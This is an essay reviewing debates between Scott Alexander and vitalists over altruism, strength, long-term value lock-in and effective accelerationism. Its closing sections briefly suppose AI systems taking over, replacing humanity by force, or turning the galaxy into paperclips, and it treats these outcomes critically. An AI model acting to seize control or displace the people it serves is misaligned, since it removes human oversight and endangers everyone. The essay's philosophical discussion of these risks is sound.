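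Whether Alexander can win over a particular vitalist depends on what that person admires. Metaphysiocrat, a commenter in the Astral Codex Ten digest, says people use "master morality" to mean two different things, dominance and excellence. Dominance is the belief that it is good to be in charge and at the top of a hierarchy. Under its code of honour, a man should be fearless, keep his promises to people he expects to deal with again, and use violence against anyone who damages his reputation, but he owes nothing to people who don't matter. Excellence is the belief that it is good to be strong, smart and capable. Metaphysiocrat thinks people feel admiration because it helps them notice who does something well and copy the technique.

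Excellence is compatible with altruism because one person's skill doesn't use up anyone else's, and often spreads. A surgeon who invents a better operation can teach it to a thousand others. Dominance conflicts with altruism because a person can rise in a hierarchy only if somebody else falls. Altruists also think the weak have claims on the strong, which someone who values dominance will find offensive.

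Alexander's definition of strength is almost entirely about excellence, with a little dominance in the clause about winning wars. Bismarck seems to want more dominance than that. In the comment Alexander reprinted, he said effective altruists and rationalists (the community of bloggers around Alexander) are much weaker than people who put their own tribe first, so their moral judgments sound to outsiders like impotent sneering. Someone who argues like this wants his own group to be stronger than other groups.

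Metaphysiocrat also suspected that people who daydream about warlords and pirates tend to be office workers who feel that others are dominating them in subtler ways. Alexander has a similar theory about his opponents' motives.

### Pretending to really try

Alexander complains in the essay that vitalist bloggers spend most of their energy criticising altruists and never practise vitalism. When they do suggest something, he says, it's usually more war, although the evidence that war strengthens a society is much weaker than the evidence that economic development does. He thinks the explanation is signalling, which means doing or saying something mainly to show others what kind of person one is. In his view, people become altruists to seem kind and vitalists to seem tough, masculine and hard-headed.

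This would explain why vitalists pick such unappealing causes. Almost everyone likes economic growth, so supporting it doesn't make anyone look tough. War and suffering are hard to endorse, so a person who endorses them stands out. Alexander says altruists make the same mistake when they campaign for clemency for serial murderers, because feeling compassion even for murderers makes them look exceptionally compassionate. Effective altruists try to restrain this tendency by calculating which causes do the most good, although he admits that some people would call their interest in shrimp welfare a new signalling game.

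Alexander doesn't name any bloggers here or count their posts, so readers have to trust his impression. Bismarck had at least suggested going to Mars. The behaviour Alexander describes also has other explanations. A blogger who sincerely believes that war makes nations great would also praise war, and bloggers of every kind spend more time criticising each other than building things.

Even if Alexander is right about the vitalists' motives, vitalism could still be right, just as cold baths could be healthy even if a man praises them only to impress his friends. Alexander thinks people take up any philosophy because of signalling, so if signalling refuted vitalism, it would refute altruism too. But if vitalists choose examples because they sound tough, the examples are a biased sample, and readers have reason to check whether war really does what the vitalists say. This doesn't affect Panickssery's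 argument, which is about what Nietzsche valued and doesn't praise war.

Alexander doubts that people could stop signalling and be honestly selfish, and he doesn't conclude that they should. For example, he has put off some tax forms for more than a year, although they would bring him a few hundred dollars a month, and a truly selfish man would have filled them in. He instead recommends an idea from Katja Grace, whose *in praise of pretending to really try* defended effective altruists against the accusation that they only pretend.

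Grace distinguishes three kinds of people. Those who really try put all their effort into whatever they believe will best achieve the goal. Those who pretend to try choose actions that make them look as though they are trying. Those who pretend to really try also want to look good, but to an audience with higher standards, which asks whether they are making an effort and whether they have chosen the best available action. Grace argues that a community influences its members mostly through what they can see each other doing, so most of what they do because of the community will be pretending of some sort. On this view, shaming the pretenders won't make them really try, and the community will lose a lot of useful work. Grace thinks the community does better to keep raising the standard. People could once look charitable by giving to any charity, but after enough criticism they have to give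 to one that works.

Alexander challenges the vitalists to do the same by building an identity around strengthening the world and feeling proud only in proportion to how much they have strengthened it. Once people hold themselves to that standard, he says, there is no longer a difference between pretending to have a virtue and having it. He also expects most of the practical disagreement with altruists to disappear.

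It's a good challenge, but Grace's method needs an audience that agrees on what success looks like. Effective altruists can compare charities by the cost of saving a life. Vitalists have no agreed measure, so their work would depend on which one they chose. Those who measured strength by health and wealth would end up close to Alexander. Those who counted masterpieces could try just as hard and fund conservatoires and talent searches, while those who wanted their own nation to dominate its rivals might work hard on weapons. Being more sincere wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to altruists. According to the Astral Codex Ten digest, Bismarck had already responded to an earlier version of some of these thoughts after a long exchange with Alexander in the comments.

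### The grooming gangs

In early 2025 Alexander made a stronger accusation in *Everyone's A Based Post-Christian Vitalist Until The Grooming Gangs Show Up*. ("Based" is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without caring who objects.) He describes a type of commenter who appears whenever he writes about charity. This person says people naturally care about their family, friends and perhaps their village, and that caring about starving children in distant countries is a misfire, like an autoimmune disease, caused by centuries of Christianity.

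Then a scandal about British grooming gangs returned to the news. In the early 2010s the authorities had broken up several organised groups that sexually abused children. Alexander says the police had deliberately ignored the gangs for years for fear of seeming racist, because most of the perpetrators were Pakistani. He noticed that some commenters who had claimed not to care about poor children in foreign countries were now furious about the abuse of poor children in Britain, and that a few wanted to invade the country.

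Alexander agrees with them about the gangs but complains that they dropped all their usual arguments against charity. None of them told people angry about the gangs to leave the problem to capitalism and invest in a start-up making better rape whistles. They no longer said that attempts to help always backfire, even though British officials were giving that as a reason not to act. They didn't treat help for poor, unskilled people as an attack on human greatness, or warn that anyone who cared about one injustice would have to spend their whole life fighting injustice. He recommends Bedari, a charity that prevents domestic abuse, mostly in Pakistan, to anyone who objects that abuse is different from disease because somebody is to blame for it.

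Alexander concludes that nobody is this kind of vitalist deep down. He thinks people start with similar sets of contradictory moral impulses and arrive at different philosophies by trying to reconcile them. In 2024 he accused vitalists of failing to act on their values, but here he denies that they hold those values. If he is right, there may be no fundamental disagreement to postpone until after the Singularity.

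Several readers thought the simpler explanation was that the victims belonged to the commenters' own ethnic group and the perpetrators didn't. Alexander accepted in the comments that anyone who said this openly would have a complete defence against his charge of inconsistency. He doubted that many people would want to say it, and added that racism alone wouldn't excuse them, since plenty of white children are suffering too. But a vitalist who puts his own people first could have been consistent all along, and Bismarck had been defending such people since the previous summer.

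Another reader objected that if it's fine not to care about children outside one's own group, then the gangs, and the relatives who refused to report them, could say they were only looking after their own. To condemn the gangs for more than choosing the wrong victims, a person needs some rule that protects every child from everyone. The reader thought that even most extreme white nationalists would accept such a rule when it came to rape.

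That argument works against people who claim to feel nothing for strangers, but less well against someone who feels compassion and still ranks greatness higher. A vitalist can be horrified by child abuse, want the police to stop it, and still prefer to spend the next million dollars on rockets. Alexander has shown that some of his commenters care more than they admit, but not how much they would give up for strangers.

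## Do the two values part at the limit, and can that question wait?

A vitalist who prefers rockets to malaria nets disagrees with altruists about how to spend the next million dollars. Vitalists also object to where altruism would ultimately lead, which Bismarck compared to *WALL-E*. In the August essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he more often hears a version with rats. If pleasure is all that matters, and a rat on heroin feels plenty of it, altruists ought to fill the universe with rats on heroin. This is an example of wireheading, or producing pleasure with drugs or brain stimulation instead of the activities that normally cause it.

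Alexander agrees that altruism would end in obese people on heroin drips if someone defined it as "creating as much happiness as possible", ignored every indirect consequence, and extended it to infinity. He adds that even putting a weight-loss drug in the drip would make this less dystopian.

He then does the same to vitalism. If it means building as many tanks as possible, society will bulldoze its cathedrals to make room for tank factories, break up happy families to send the children to the iron mines, and turn its scientists into gunners. If a vitalist replies that the goal is to overcome challenges, Alexander imagines robots that give everyone testosterone and whip them for twenty hours a day until they lift 0.01 kg more than their previous best. If the goal is beauty, he imagines a robot in the Andromeda Galaxy that makes a billion beautiful marble statues every second, long after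 humans have died out.

Alexander admits that nobody wants these extremes. Vitalists picture a flourishing society with plenty of heroism, and altruists picture one without sickness or poverty. Both ideals sound good when described loosely but become monstrous when someone turns them into functions and maximises them. Alexander writes, "That's not a problem with altruism, it's a problem with infinity." He thinks critics should therefore hold both to the same standard, instead of letting vitalists be vague while demanding a formula from altruists.

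This is a fair rule, but the tanks are a poor match for the heroin. A tank is only a means to strength, while many altruists want happiness for its own sake. The altruist equivalent of the tanks would be a society that builds nothing but hospitals. The weights and the statues are better matches for the heroin, because some vitalists value struggle or beauty for its own sake.

Alexander acknowledges that some altruists accept the heroin drips, so the *WALL-E* objection describes them accurately. He isn't sure whether he agrees with them. He would prefer eternal bliss to a world where people fight meaningless wars just to satisfy a vitalist's checklist, but he is "holding out for something better than either".

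### The tails come apart

Alexander had worked out the idea behind this reply six years earlier, in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). His first example is muscle strength. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, so it is useful to call Mike Tyson strong without listing every part of him. But the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Suppose arm and grip strength follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. Someone whose arm strength is four standard deviations above average will typically have a remarkable grip, 3.6 standard deviations above average, but somebody with a slightly weaker arm may well have a stronger grip.

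He thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Children learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family or a prisoner in constant pain, and these cases don't reveal which of the three the word means. Two people could give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean slightly different things by it.

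Alexander argues that people learn morality from easy cases too, where every moral system agrees that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. He calls these cases Mediocristan, another of Taleb's words, and contrasts them with Extremistan, where the systems disagree. Utilitarianism leads to the rats on heroin, while religious morality leads to people spending all their time singing praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The comparison with muscles fails here, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a religious person would find a universe of euphoric nerve tissue abominable.

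So Alexander switches to an analogy with the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. He has moral intuitions in favor of following all the lines at once, so every terminus seems repugnant to him.

In 2024, he used this idea to reassure people that altruism and vitalism belong together. But an altruist and a vitalist could both dread the extremes and still prefer different futures short of them. In one possible future, everyone lives a long and pleasant life and hardly anyone attempts anything difficult. In another, people are less happy, and many die trying to reach other stars, but some succeed and write great epics about it. An altruist could choose the pleasant future and a vitalist the heroic one,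 although neither future maximises anything.

Panickssery's society of free poets and slaves raises a similar problem. Nobody would need advanced technology to set it up, so a vitalist who wants such a society disagrees with altruists long before anybody reaches Extremistan.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten compared Alexander's argument to Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The reader thought that altruism and vitalism might be opposite ends of a trade-off, and that people need both in order to survive and thrive in the long run. That may be right, but people could agree that both extremes are bad and still not know how much happiness to give up for strength.

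### While there is still work to do

Alexander's other defence is that the nightmares ignore indirect effects. Even a fanatical tank-builder needs happy families, because they raise well-adjusted children who can build the next generation of tanks. The fanatic also needs scientists, since a theoretical discovery may one day improve the tanks. Even cathedrals can be useful to the fanatic, if they inspire awe of a God who commands people to build more tanks. Altruists need the same families to staff hospitals and the same scientists to discover malaria drugs. Alexander argues that both goals produce a recognisable society with most good things in it, as long as there are new technologies to discover and new generations to raise.

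Alexander admits that this is "kind of a patch". Once robots can do everything and there is nothing left to invent, the altruist no longer needs scientists and can connect everyone to the drips, and the vitalist can send the robots to the tank factories. He says that no existing philosophy is ready for such a world, which he half-jokingly dates to 2045, and that vitalism handles it no better than altruism.

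The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They point out that people with very different values agree on the importance of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. They expect this agreement to break down as people get all the health and wealth they can use and turn to what they want for its own sake. Even two theories of wellbeing could then favor different lives. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what one desires would see no value in that.

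Their work also suggests that second-order effects do less than Alexander hopes before that point. They compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who reads because being well-read is useful. Both buy books, but Alice will probably end up with far more. Similarly, a tank-builder who tolerates cathedrals because they are good for morale will build fewer than someone who loves them. The two societies might both be recognisable but differ greatly in how much beauty, comfort or ambition they contain.

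### Leaving it until later

Alexander ends by proposing that altruists and vitalists leave their differences over terminal values until after the Singularity, "just like every other impossible ethical paradox". This is sensible advice for two people deciding whether to fund a malaria vaccine. There is also a good reason not to settle the question too early. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for one specific utopia, because nobody knows enough about the best possible future, and locking in today's best guesses could make mistakes permanent.

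However, waiting only works if people can still choose when the time comes, and they may not have long. According to Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain), yet almost nobody has described what should come afterwards.

MacAskill thinks several developments that could fix the course of the future are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive now, though he isn't confident that they will happen. His examples in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* include institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, and the design of new kinds of beings. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, roughly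 how much better or worse it might still turn out, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock in* that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible.

Such a decision might not look like a choice between happiness and strength. Suppose governments agree that whoever reaches a star system first may keep it. Groups that love expansion will race to claim as many as they can, and most of the universe will already be taken when groups that care more about the happiness of people on Earth arrive.

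The people who choose may also change. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the Mormon church endorsed polygamy until it came under heavy pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president had a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Similarly, Chappell worries that in the long-term future, people who grow up in perfect comfort might stop wanting anything else. If vitalists agree to wait, there could be none left to take part in the decision.

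Alexander might hope that superintelligent advisers would settle the matter, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the same values. They agree that AI could clear up factual disputes, and altruists and vitalists do disagree about some facts, such as whether hardship produces greatness. But if there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem so alien that few people want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up with the same ones. Alexander called himself an ethical subjectivist in 2018, so he should expect the disagreement to survive. He also said that year that people's moral intuitions "hopelessly diverge" when they discuss how to arrange the world after the Singularity, which is a reason not to put off the discussion until then.

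MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. For example, people who want an ordinary utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also create a society that is both very blissful and very wise. Altruists and vitalists might similarly agree on people who are both happy and capable of great things, which sounds like the "something better" that Alexander is holding out for.

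Altruists would find it harder to accept a division of the galaxies if the vitalists planned to fill theirs with wars, because altruists care about suffering wherever it happens. This also leaves them open to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Bargaining can also fail if a few people hold all the power and don't need to bargain, or if each side wants as much as possible of something so specific that no compromise produces much of what either wants.

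Waiting could also make a bargain harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people today would be satisfied with a moderate amount of the things they want most. Once they are enormously rich and have those things, each further galaxy may matter to them as much as the last, which would make them harder to satisfy. Altruists and vitalists might therefore do better to agree on how to share the future before either side knows how much of it they will control.

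### A future without people

Effective accelerationists want to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The movement's founders, who write as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, explain why in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. In their account, life does this by copying itself, intelligence finds patterns that lead to more resources, and capitalism directs those resources to the companies and other groups most useful to civilisation. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture ever more energy. Its founders prefer markets to central control because they think regulators suppress the variety that a civilisation needs to adapt.

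E/acc partly fits Alexander's definition of vitalism, since a civilisation with more energy can achieve more of its goals. Like many vitalists, e/acc's founders also admire competition and think a society that tries to stay as it is will fail. But Alexander doesn't compare e/acc with vitalism in the August essay, and Jezos and bayeslord don't mention Nietzsche in their notes.

But Alexander's vitalist wants to strengthen a society, while Jezos and bayeslord want intelligence to grow, and they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They think consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. A vitalist who wants heroes like Achilles, or a strong America, could find that future as empty as the statues in Andromeda.

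Another problem with their appeal to physics is that a natural tendency doesn't give anyone a reason to help it along. One reader imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses on the grounds that the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. Jezos and bayeslord could reply that growth and intelligence are good anyway, but they would have to argue for that without relying on thermodynamics.

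Alexander compared e/acc with effective altruism in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He had once thought their values could not be reconciled, but found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In one, AIs with hopes and dreams of their own colonise the galaxy, make art that humans can't understand, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

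The paperclip machine might do very well if capturing energy were all that mattered. Jezos and bayeslord say nobody needs to worry about such "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them, but they offer no experiment or example as support. Alexander hopes that anything smart enough to outcompete humans will be conscious, but he thinks consciousness might accompany only a small subset of useful ways to process information, in which case competition could eliminate consciousness.

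Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect people to avoid the question by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. He also objects to AIs that would replace humanity by force, just as he would resist an alien fleet that came to take the Earth, however advanced the aliens were.

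Happiness isn't on Alexander's list of requirements. An altruist would presumably want to add it, and a vitalist might add courage or ambition. Alexander says the kind of AI he would trust with the future won't appear by default, so people have to make it. They would have to do that before handing over the future, and they can't do it without deciding which of these qualities matter.
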